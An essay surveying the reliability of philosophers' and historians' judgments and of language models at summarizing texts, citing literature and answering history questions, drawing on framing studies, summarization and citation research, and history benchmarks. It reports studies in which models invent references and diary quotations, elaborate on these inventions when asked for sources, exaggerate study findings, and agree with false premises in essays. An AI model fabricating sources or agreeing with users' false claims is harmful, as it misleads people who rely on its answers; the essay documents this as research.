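The gap between the two groups' differences is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the philosophers' own difference of 47 points is hard to dismiss. Ignoring sampling error, it means that at least 47% of philosophers would have chosen the gamble under one wording and refused it under the other.

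The same ceiling on reliability applies here. If the gamble is the right choice, philosophers were right 79% of the time in one wording and 32% in the other, for an average of 55.5%. If the safe program is right, the average is 44.5%. So across the two wordings, they did at best slightly better than chance. This conclusion doesn't follow if both choices are permissible, but it would still be odd for the choice to depend so heavily on a verb.

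The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two wordings may not be equivalent. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe program look better, and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which makes it look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second scenario each person saw, but those answers moved back toward 50%.

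Nothing the researchers tried made the effects smaller. Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one, but the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much. The effects were also no smaller among participants who were familiar with the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or reported having a stable opinion about it beforehand. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated the pair equivalent varied from 26% to 56% depending on order, although the sample included only 99 specialists and the comparison with other philosophers was inconclusive.

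In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Endorsement was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The 2015 study did not replicate this effect, with endorsement at 59% and 62%. Philosophers' general principles may be steadier than their reactions to cases, though the 2015 study found other signs that the cases people read can shift the principles they endorse.

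### The expertise defence

Psychologists had found effects like these in ordinary people before anyone tested philosophers. The usual reply, called the expertise defence, was that philosophical training protects judgements about cases from irrelevant influences. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better. They tested for actor-observer bias, where people judge an act differently depending on whether they or someone else would be doing it. Philosophers' intuitions were different but no better, since their bias was about as large as non-philosophers' and went in the opposite direction.

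Other tests have mostly had similar results. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) used a validated test to identify people who knew the free will debate well, and found that their extraversion still influenced their judgements. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers are better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing inferences that a word normally invites but the context rules out, yet they are just as prone to the bias that this skill should prevent.

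Later work has also confirmed the order effects in moral philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021). Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople on five known biases, and their results were slightly more favourable to the defence. Some of the biases affected the ethicists, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople.

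Training probably fails here because philosophers who misjudge a trolley case never find out, so they can't learn from the mistake the way a chess player learns from misjudging a position and losing the game.

The defence is more plausible for skill at reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. And 98 seconds is very little time. Someone writing a paper on the trolley problem will spend months on it, compare the cases in both orders many times, and hear from colleagues who disagree. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on these cases, would change her mind with the order of presentation, but they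 couldn't find a level of expertise at which the order effect went away.

### Do philosophers agree about arguments?

If philosophers are better at arguments than at verdicts, they might also agree more about arguments. Cooper and colleagues think they do. They note that few big debates have ended, but that both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments. This seems to describe textbooks accurately. A compatibilist who teaches free will has to cover van Inwagen's argument, and will probably present it as serious.

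The PhilPapers Survey complicates this a little. Although 80% of respondents accept that there is a knowable external world, they don't agree on why the sceptic is wrong. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which reply is strongest, only 23% chose the most popular one, which is roughly that we have practical reasons to believe in an external world, and 22% chose the reply that an external world best explains our experience. Perhaps philosophers agree much more about which arguments deserve an answer than about which ones succeed.

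### The dispute over progress

Philosophers could be unreliable today but improving. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) accepts that philosophy makes progress but argues that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions nearly as much as scientists have. In 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. Mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not all agreed on an answer to any of its problems.

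Chalmers's explanation is that opponents of a philosophical argument can nearly always deny one of its premises without giving up much. For example, a compatibilist who can't fault the logic of Tomas's argument can deny the premise that we have no say over whatever follows from things we have no say over. The compatibilist's view becomes slightly stranger and more sophisticated, and the debate continues.

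He does think philosophers agree on smaller points, especially negative ones. His main example is that knowledge isn't just justified true belief. A woman who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but most people would say she doesn't know it. But in the 2020 survey, 24% of those who answered the question on the analysis of knowledge accepted or leaned toward justified true belief.

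Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017) he argues that people mistake a series of different questions on one topic for a single question that never gets answered. Descartes, for example, held that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and took this as evidence that the mind isn't a bodily thing. Hardly any dualist would rely on that now. Today's dualists ask whether physics could explain conscious experience, which is a different question, though both are called "the mind-body problem".

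Stoljar and Chalmers can both be right about most of this, because Stoljar counts old questions that philosophers have dealt with, while Chalmers counts big questions on which they now agree. Chalmers's count is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a philosopher's verdict on free will today.

### One philosopher, a panel or a community

To judge whether a model is more reliable than human philosophers, we could compare it with a single philosopher, a panel, or the whole community of philosophers who criticise one another over decades. These comparisons can easily have different results.

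The experiments on order and wording tested philosophers individually, and mostly measured their quick reactions. A model that gave the same verdict in both orders would be more consistent than those philosophers, but its verdict could still be wrong.

A panel can do better than its members. Suppose $n$ people, where $n$ is odd, vote independently on a question with two answers, and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

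$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member of a panel independently has a probability $p = 0.6$ of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time on a panel of 11 and about 98% of the time on a panel of 101. With $p = 0.4$, the larger panel does worse than the smaller one, and their majorities are right about 2% and 25% of the time, respectively.

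*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) argues that we usually have no good reason to think philosophers are more likely to be right than wrong. Smith worries less about the independence of their judgments, since philosophers read each other but generally make up their own minds, than about myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already believes. In a classic experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two made-up studies, and each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from this bias, so a philosopher with strong opinions will tend to end up right only if she started out right.

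The survey can't settle how reliable philosophers are. If 70% of them are moral realists, their average chance of being right is about 0.7 if realism is true and about 0.3 if it isn't, so the theorem only helps people who already know whether realism is true. Smith allows that agreement might mean more on abstract questions where people have no prior convictions, but she notes that philosophers can pick up convictions in graduate school. G. A. Cohen observed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford believed in the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those educated at Harvard mostly didn't.

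Panels also make shared biases worse. Suppose 11 philosophers read the disease scenario and vote without discussing it. At the rates in the 2015 study, a majority would choose the gamble about 98.5% of the time if the options mentioned deaths, and about 10% of the time if they mentioned lives saved. The wording would sway the panel nearly twice as much as it sways one philosopher. Giving half the members each wording would help, and a discussion might also help if someone noticed the effect of the wording.

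The philosophical community has advantages that a vote can't measure. Over decades, its members find missing premises, build counterexamples and drop the worst versions of each view. Sometimes they even abandon their own arguments, as Frank Jackson did with his knowledge argument against physicalism. Such changes of mind are rare, or at least they rarely change a view's overall support much. Among philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points, although changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

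It is harder to say what the community knows. Chalmers thinks that a philosopher with a good argument can know an answer that her peers reject, but that the community doesn't know it until enough of them agree. Philosophers are also reluctant to accept one another's conclusions on trust. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that this is strange, because they split the big questions into small technical ones as if they meant to rely on each other's results. A chemist will use a boiling point that a stranger measured, but a philosopher who hears that someone has refuted van Inwagen will want to see the refutation and will probably reject one of its premises.

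## Summaries of philosophical texts and literature

A philosopher has to know what van Inwagen's premises are before she can reject one. If she asks a language model for a summary, anyone with the book can check it. Summaries should therefore be among the easier kinds of philosophical work to grade, but a grader can still give high marks to one that gets the main point wrong.

### Precision and recall

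One way to grade a summary is to split it into single claims and check each against the source. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's main claims that the summary contains:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims in the summary}}{\text{all claims in the summary}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{main claims of the source in the summary}}{\text{all main claims of the source}}$$

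A summary that consists of one true sentence about a long book has perfect precision but very low recall, because it omits most of the book's main claims. If it included all of those claims along with many invented ones, it would have perfect recall but low precision.

David Hume's "Of Miracles", a section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), is about when a report of a miracle deserves belief. A grader might list ten main claims:

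1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence.
2. We trust testimony because experience shows that witnesses are usually accurate.
3. When evidence conflicts, we should weigh one side against the other.
4. A miracle violates a law of nature.
5. Uniform experience supports the laws of nature, so it counts against any miracle.
6. No miracle in history has had enough honest and educated witnesses.
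7. People enjoy wonder, so they believe and repeat marvellous stories.
8. Most miracle stories come from "ignorant and barbarous" nations.
9. The miracles of rival religions count against each other.
10. Testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

Suppose a summary gives the first nine claims correctly and ends, "So no testimony, however good, could ever justify belief in a miracle." Nine of its ten claims are right and it contains nine of Hume's ten, so it scores 90% on both measures. But Hume allows that good enough testimony could justify belief in a miracle. He imagines authors in every language agreeing that total darkness covered the earth for eight days from 1 January 1600, and thinks philosophers should accept that it happened and look for the cause. He denies only that testimony could prove a miracle well enough to found a religion on it,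 and he asks readers to notice that limitation. Some commentators think his argument rules out all testimony for miracles, because he is harsher elsewhere in the essay, but they still have to account for the darkness example.

Suppose a second summary contains only claims 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10, and wrongly adds that the darkness lasted ten days. Its precision is 83% and its recall is 50%. It scores lower than the first summary on both measures, although it conveys Hume's conclusion better.

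The grader could fix this by giving the conclusion extra weight. If claim 10 has weight $w$ and the other nine have weight 1 each, the first summary's recall is $9/(9+w)$ and the second's is $(4+w)/(9+w)$, so the second's is higher only if $w > 5$. Someone therefore has to identify the conclusion and decide that it matters more than five times as much as each other claim, which takes some expertise when the text is difficult.

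Using a model as the grader may not help. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a model's ratings with human ratings of how faithfully interpretations reflected people's words. The model marked down some interpretations for going beyond the literal wording, though the human raters thought they were accurate. It also gave top marks to some that repeated the topic without really interpreting it. A grader like this might pass the false sentence about Hume, because that sentence is about testimony and miracles and sounds like him.

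### Overgeneralization in summaries of science

The best evidence on dropped qualifications comes from summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. It checked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the quantity ("75% of patients" becomes "patients"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

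For example, one study concluded that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion didn't mention.

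Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. For the 100 full articles, all medical, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. Broad conclusions were not significantly more common in the experts' summaries than in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), though this comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

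Asking for accuracy made things worse. When the request told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. For 100 medical abstracts, these are the shares of summaries with a broad generalization that the original lacked:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
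| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. Compared with the original abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.6 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B. ChatGPT-4.5 did better than most of the new models, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human preferences may be part of the cause, because raters may prefer confident answers to hedged ones. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so the trend may not have continued.

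Repeating the tests made no significant difference to the results. A model can therefore be quite consistent in its summaries and still exaggerate.

None of these texts was philosophical, and part of the method wouldn't work on philosophy. Philosophers already write in the present tense about whole categories, as in "knowledge requires belief", so a summary in the same style hasn't broadened the claim. The third change applies better to philosophy. Suppose a paper argues that if fish feel pain, we have some reason not to eat them, and a model summarizes it as an argument that eating fish is wrong. The summary drops the condition and turns one reason into a verdict. The percentages above are not error rates for philosophy, but a model that learned to sound confident about drug trials may well sound confident about philosophical arguments too.

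### Tests closer to philosophy

Few studies test language models directly on philosophy, and studies that check a model's exposition against encyclopedia articles or primary texts are especially hard to find. The philosophy section of *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research, covers work on whether GPT-3 could imitate Daniel Dennett, and on how early chatbots such as Bard and Llama 2 compared when researchers used religious texts as a benchmark. Imitation is a poor test of exposition, because a text can sound like Dennett while attributing to him a view he never held.

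*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) comes closest to testing attribution. Shi and Haupt asked seven models (one of them a retrained version of another) to answer the PhilPapers Survey's questions as each of 277 philosophers who had made their own answers public. They gave the models facts about each philosopher, such as specialism, doctoral institution and graduation year. The real answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' answers. The models also exaggerated how much specialists in a field agree with one another.

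Accurate guessing would produce some of the missing variety. Most philosophers in the survey favour moral realism, so someone who knows nothing else about them should guess "realist" every time, and those guesses would not vary. The stereotypes about specialists are harder to excuse, because some of them had no support in the survey data. Retraining a small model on philosophers' answers made the connections between its answers more realistic but the answers even less varied.

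The models in this study had no writings to work from, but a model asked about an obscure philosopher may have little more to go on than her field and a few facts about her career. It could easily attribute to her the opinions that people in her field supposedly hold.

Other tests measure whether models recall facts and admit when they can't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 hard questions in six fields, without letting them look anything up. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes one from philosophy, about the year Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The instructions told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. On its high setting, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36%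 and wrong on about 31%. These results cover all six fields together, so they don't show how well either model knows philosophy.

### Invented references

References are easier to test, because a database search can usually show whether a publication exists. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked 69,557 of them against three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In an early study that Naser describes, Walters and Wilder (2023) checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were made up.

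Newer models weren't always better in Naser's test either. GPT-5-mini did much better than the older GPT-4o-mini, at 45.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%. Most of the ten models were small and cheap, so the figures are weak evidence about the best ones. The figures are also slightly too high, because a second check of 75 references counted as invented found that 8 were real. The rate for philosophy could differ. Philosophers cite a lot of books and chapters, which might be harder to match than journal articles.

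In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found an even wider range across 13 models, from 14% to 95%. They also surveyed 97 researchers, and 76.7% of the reviewers among them said they don't thoroughly check references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented.

A reference can also be partly wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes papers that don't exist from real papers cited with the wrong authors, year or journal. The second kind of error wastes less of a reader's time because searching for the title will usually find the paper.

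### PhilLit

In February 2026 the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Marco Meyer announced PhilLit, a free tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude and writes literature reviews for philosophers. The user types in a topic or question. One AI agent divides it into areas, others search for literature on each area, and further agents plan and write the review. The review is 3,000 to 4,000 words long, organized around the main positions and debates, and comes with an annotated bibliography.

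Himmelreich and Meyer explain in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* that PhilLit takes papers only from academic sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PhilPapers and CrossRef. It then checks each bibliographic detail, such as the author, year or page range, against database records and removes any it can't confirm. They accept that this may leave gaps, such as a missing volume number, but claim that the bibliography won't contain fabrications.

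PhilLit's developers think a good review should interpret its sources accurately, cover the field and be perceptive, but they say they don't know how far PhilLit's reviews do this. They announced two studies in which philosophers would judge reviews, the first on topics the philosophers already know well. No results seem to be public yet.

The reference check doesn't cover what the overview says about each work. Mona, the student who credited van Inwagen's argument to Frankfurt, could have cited Frankfurt's 1969 paper with the right title, journal and page numbers and passed the check, but she would still be wrong about what the paper argues. Gallant Lab's *literature review toolkit*, a similar tool for scientists, has the same limit. It uses scripts to check citations, but an AI agent writes the summaries from abstracts rather than full papers. That would be risky for philosophy, because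 an abstract rarely has room for a paper's qualifications.

In the 75 comments under the announcement, only the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell clearly described running PhilLit himself. He was enthusiastic about the project and had only practical complaints. His access keys didn't reach the searching agents, so they worked without the web search they were supposed to use. The run also cost a little over $20, more than the makers' estimate of $9 to $13.

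Most of the other objections were about whether philosophers should want such a tool. One commenter compared it to a novelist having AI read fiction for them, and another expected it to lead to more citations of papers that nobody had read. David Wallace replied that the answer depends on the purpose of philosophical research, and that if the purpose is to increase human understanding, people should judge the tool by its results. A commenter who liked the idea worried that the tool would favour prestigious work. Himmelreich admitted that it had no built-in protection against bias, but he expected it to be less biased than asking colleagues.

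The comments contain surprisingly little about whether PhilLit describes philosophers' views correctly. According to Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers’ Discussion of AI*, when a reader asked ChatGPT to predict the comments, it predicted worries about subtle mischaracterization even where the citations were genuine. That seems to me the right worry.

### Which errors a non-expert could catch

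| Error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False reference | A paper that Frankfurt never wrote | Search for the title |
| Misattribution | Crediting van Inwagen's argument to Frankfurt | Read the paper, or a good account of it |
| Dropped qualification | "No testimony could ever justify belief in a miracle" | Find the passage where Hume limits his conclusion |
| Textbook reading in place of the text | Quoting "I think, therefore I am" from Descartes's *Meditations* | Read the text closely |

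Anyone can catch a false reference in a minute or two. Misattribution takes longer to catch, and searching for a quotation isn't always enough. The claim that justice is the advantage of the stronger is in Plato's *Republic*, but the speaker is Thrasymachus, and Socrates spends the following pages arguing against it. A non-expert who read those pages would realize that it isn't Plato's view.

Dropped qualifications are harder to notice, because nothing in the summary shows that anything is missing. A non-expert with the essay open could catch the mistake about Hume, because Hume draws attention to his qualification. Many philosophers put theirs in a footnote or state them only once, dozens of pages before the claim they apply to.

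When a model gives the textbook reading instead of what the text says, the error may be the hardest to catch. In the *Meditations*, Descartes writes that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it. The famous "I think, therefore I am" comes from his other works, and scholars argue about whether he infers his existence from his thinking or simply sees that he exists. The famous phrase is so common that a model answering from memory is likely to produce it. A non-expert who searched the book would notice the different wording but might not see why it matters.

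Comparing summaries from several models wouldn't necessarily expose a misreading. Naser found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, presumably because models rarely invent the same paper. But models can easily learn the same misreading of Descartes, since they train on many of the same textbooks and web pages.

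## Historical knowledge and historical summaries

Readers can't check a history of the Roman Empire against the empire itself, as they can check a summary of Hume against his essay. A definite number of people lived in the empire at its peak, but historians have to estimate that number from incomplete evidence. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues note in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* that the estimates range from 50 million to over 150 million. History is a useful middle case because there is a fact of the matter, as in mathematics, but much of the evidence has disappeared and experts have to infer some of the answers.

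### A date, a cause and an interpretation

In 1898 the Labour Group won an election in West Ham, an industrial borough on the eastern edge of London. The historian Jim Clifford wrote a book that links the victory to a "water famine", a water shortage caused by drought. His argument involves claims of three kinds, and a writer could go wrong on each:

| Level | Claim | What would count as an error |
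|---|---|---|
| Date | The Labour Group won in 1898 | Giving another year |
| Cause | The water famine helped it to win | Blaming a flood, or something that happened after the vote |
| Interpretation | Leading early in the crisis gave the group a local legitimacy that latecomers lacked | Ignoring contrary evidence, or presenting one historian's argument as settled |

Election records settle the date, but they can't settle the cause in the same way because nobody can rerun the election without the drought. Historians can still test a causal claim, for example by checking whether Labour candidates did equally well in places with plenty of water. Two careful historians can disagree about interpretation without either making a mistake that a grader could mark. The errors in the last row resemble the faults a grader would look for in an essay on free will.

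In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, Clifford (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable why the Labour Group won. The model gave a fluent version of the usual explanation, citing new trade unions, the strikes of 1889 and enthusiasm for municipal socialism. It also guessed at an environmental cause, but suggested flooding rather than drought. A reader who didn't know about the drought would have had little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

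### HiST-LLM

Hauser and colleagues built their test from the Seshat Global History Databank, which researchers have been compiling since 2011. They used 36,000 data points about more than 600 past societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each data point records whether a society had some feature, such as writing, during a particular period. Research assistants take the information from published scholarship and write a justification for each entry. Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the entries, and the researchers expected review to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

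The databank separates direct evidence from inference. If archaeologists dig up a city's tax records on clay tablets, a historian would record writing as "present" in that city. If they find no tablets there, but a neighbouring king's archive mentions letters from the city, a historian might record writing as "inferred present". The other two values are "absent" and "inferred absent".

The researchers turned each entry into a multiple-choice question with these four values as the options. They told the models to act as history experts, gave them four solved examples, and asked them to reason before answering. Because "present" was the right answer to 47% of the questions, a model that always chose it would look better than it was. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of answer equal weight:

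$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

Here $a_1$ is the share of "present" questions that the model got right, and the other terms are the corresponding shares for the other three answers. A model that always chooses "present" gets 100% for $a_1$ and zero for the rest, so it scores 25%, the same as guessing at random.

In August 2024 the best of seven models, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0%, and the worst, the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 33.6%. The task was still difficult without the distinction between evidence and inference. When the only answers were "present" and "absent", the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.2%, and guessing would get 50%. Ordinary accuracy is higher, at about 53% for GPT-4 Turbo on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page, but a model that answered "present" every time would score only six points lower.

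The same model, GPT-4 Turbo, had scored 95.8% on a multiple-choice test of high-school world history. A model can evidently answer questions about what textbooks cover and still do poorly on topics such as the law courts of a kingdom that few textbooks mention.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but no historian took the test. The correct answers came from many specialists' published work, and a specialist on Rome would probably do badly on Polynesia. GPT-4 Turbo's 46% is therefore well below what the profession collectively knows, but it might be above what one historian would score on questions about the whole world.

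The models' scores also varied by region:

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |

The low scores for Africa and Oceania fit the common worry that models are less accurate about places that English-language writers have neglected, but Europe's middling score does not. The results by period are also surprising, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on the years from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those from 1500 to 2000 CE. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models do better on early societies because our knowledge of them is limited, and do worse on later ones because they are more complex. Part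 of the difference may be an artefact, because if one of the four answers never occurs in an early period, guessing among the other three gets a third of the marks instead of a quarter.

### How far scores have moved

The Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, said the team looked forward to testing newer models such as o3. Other tests give some idea of what newer models can do, but they can't show how much models have improved on HiST-LLM's questions.

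HistBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests skills closer to research than to recall. Its 414 questions, described in *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning*, cover 29 ancient and modern languages, and some require reading a manuscript or interpreting an image. GPT-4o answered 18.6% correctly, Grok 3 17.6%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 15.0%. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

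A Polish exam allows a better comparison between generations. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the history papers that Polish school-leavers sat in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Most questions ask for a short written answer about a text, picture or table, and each paper ends with an essay. The researchers ran every question three times, and an experienced examiner cross-checked the marking. Averaged over the three papers, the scores were:

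| Company | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 88.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 86.1% | GPT-5.4 | 92.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 95.6% | Grok 4.20 | 88.8% |

Three of the four companies' models improved a lot. The pupils averaged 44.1%, and every model did at least as well as the top 6% of them. The totals somewhat overstate how well the models did compared with the pupils, because the models did best on essays, which counted for more of their marks. Each model wrote on all three essay topics, while a pupil chose one, so essays made up half of a model's marks and a quarter of a pupil's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86.1% on the 2023 paper works out as full marks for the essays and about 72% for the short answers.

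The models may also have seen the exam papers and official answers in training, since both are online. But they did worst on questions about communist Poland, and the researchers point out that memorized answers wouldn't produce that pattern.

On the short answers, almost all the models did better on world history than on Polish history, by up to 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the two best models, so it may be closing, at least for a country as well documented as Poland.

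*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history tests and finds that scores fall sharply when the questions move from multiple choice to open-ended answers, from Western to global history, or from material in the models' training data to material outside it. In the Polish results, however, models wrote out their answers and still did very well, so the level of the questions may matter more than their format.

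### Grading a written account

Choosing "present" from a list is different from writing an account that someone could rely on. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested written answers with 400 questions about the imperial examinations that selected China's officials for over 1,300 years. Historians wrote an average of 27 criteria for each question, as in claim-level scoring of summaries, but with different weights and with penalties for serious errors:

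$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{points for criteria met} - \text{penalties}}{\text{points available}}\right)$$

If the criteria for a question are worth 40 points, an answer that earns 14 and loses 2 for an invented fact gets 12 out of 40, or 30%.

Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest of 18 models, with 28.1%, on questions that asked for explanations of terms, facts and historical developments. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 14.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.0%, all with extended reasoning switched on. Another task told the models to write an essay as an examination candidate would have. Qwen3-Max scored 87.1% on that task but only 17.7% on explaining the examination system.

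Qwen3-235B lost marks mostly for leaving things out, since no type of penalty applied to its answers more than about 4% of the time. A score of 28% therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the answer was false. The models were especially bad at handling conflicting records and opinions. Most met 12% or less of the criteria for this, and none met more than about 23%.

The grader was a language model, DeepSeek-R1, whose marks had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks. It was also one of the 18 models tested and came second, so its marks may be biased in its own favour. It could also have missed invented facts that a historian would have noticed.

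This test did have a human baseline of about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The historians could use reference works, and they did far better than the models at explaining terms and facts. The best models were competitive with them on historical reasoning and on the candidates' essays. A fluent argument can earn marks even when the writer is hazy about the details, which may explain why the models came closer to the historians on these tasks.

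The Polish essays had a similar problem. Some topics asked whether a claim was right, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century, and the expected answer was "no" or "only partly". GPT-5.4 wrongly agreed with the claim it was given in two-thirds of its essays on these topics, apparently six out of nine. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly argued against the claim in 78% of its essays, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 33%. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for essays that took the right side.

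Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essays reward fluency over historical thinking. An examiner could reply that a school essay should earn marks for its evidence and structure, whichever side it takes. That may be fair to pupils, but marks given this way don't help someone who wants to know why Poland declined.

Clifford noticed the same readiness to agree when he asked several models how increasing violence on cotton plantations helped to modernize the American economy. His question deliberately assumed a thesis from Edward Baptist's *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014). Most of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, presented the thesis as fact. Gemini wrote that each enslaved person's daily picking rose by about 400% between 1800 and 1860, purely because of violence and coercion. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode dispute this and attribute much of the increase to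 better varieties of cotton. Claude Fable 5.1 first warned that the thesis was contested, then explained their challenge. This was one question, but it shows that a model can report a dispute without being asked to.

### The primary-source objection

Some historians see a more basic problem. Sand (2026), in *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, objects that chatbots repeat the most popular account of the past and obscure primary sources, the documents such as letters and diaries left by people who lived through it.

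Sand teaches Japanese history and uses an August 1944 diary entry by a 16-year-old girl in the Japanese countryside. The girl had read a newspaper report about civilians who killed themselves at the end of the Battle of Saipan, and she hoped to be as strong as the women who had died there. Her family printed the diary privately, and Sand's translation isn't online.

In 2026, Sand asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan. Gemini Pro claimed that she was a typist on the island and that her diary showed growing disillusionment with the war. It also gave the diary an opening line from a soldier's diary often quoted online. ChatGPT made up several lines of quotation. When Sand asked for sources, both added to their accounts. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of the diary.

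Sand thinks the chatbots put the girl in the battle because nearly everything in English that connects Japan with Saipan is about it. He suspects that such inventions are fundamental to how chatbots work. DeepSeek's answer counts against that, and Sand hesitates to generalize from one quick test. But the inventions weren't random. The real girl found the story of the suicides inspiring, while Gemini's version of her became disillusioned, as a modern reader might expect.

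Heppler's *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025) adds that models can't read a source against the grain or interpret what an archive leaves out. A historian might notice that a landlord's records never mention the labourers' wives, and ask who kept them out.

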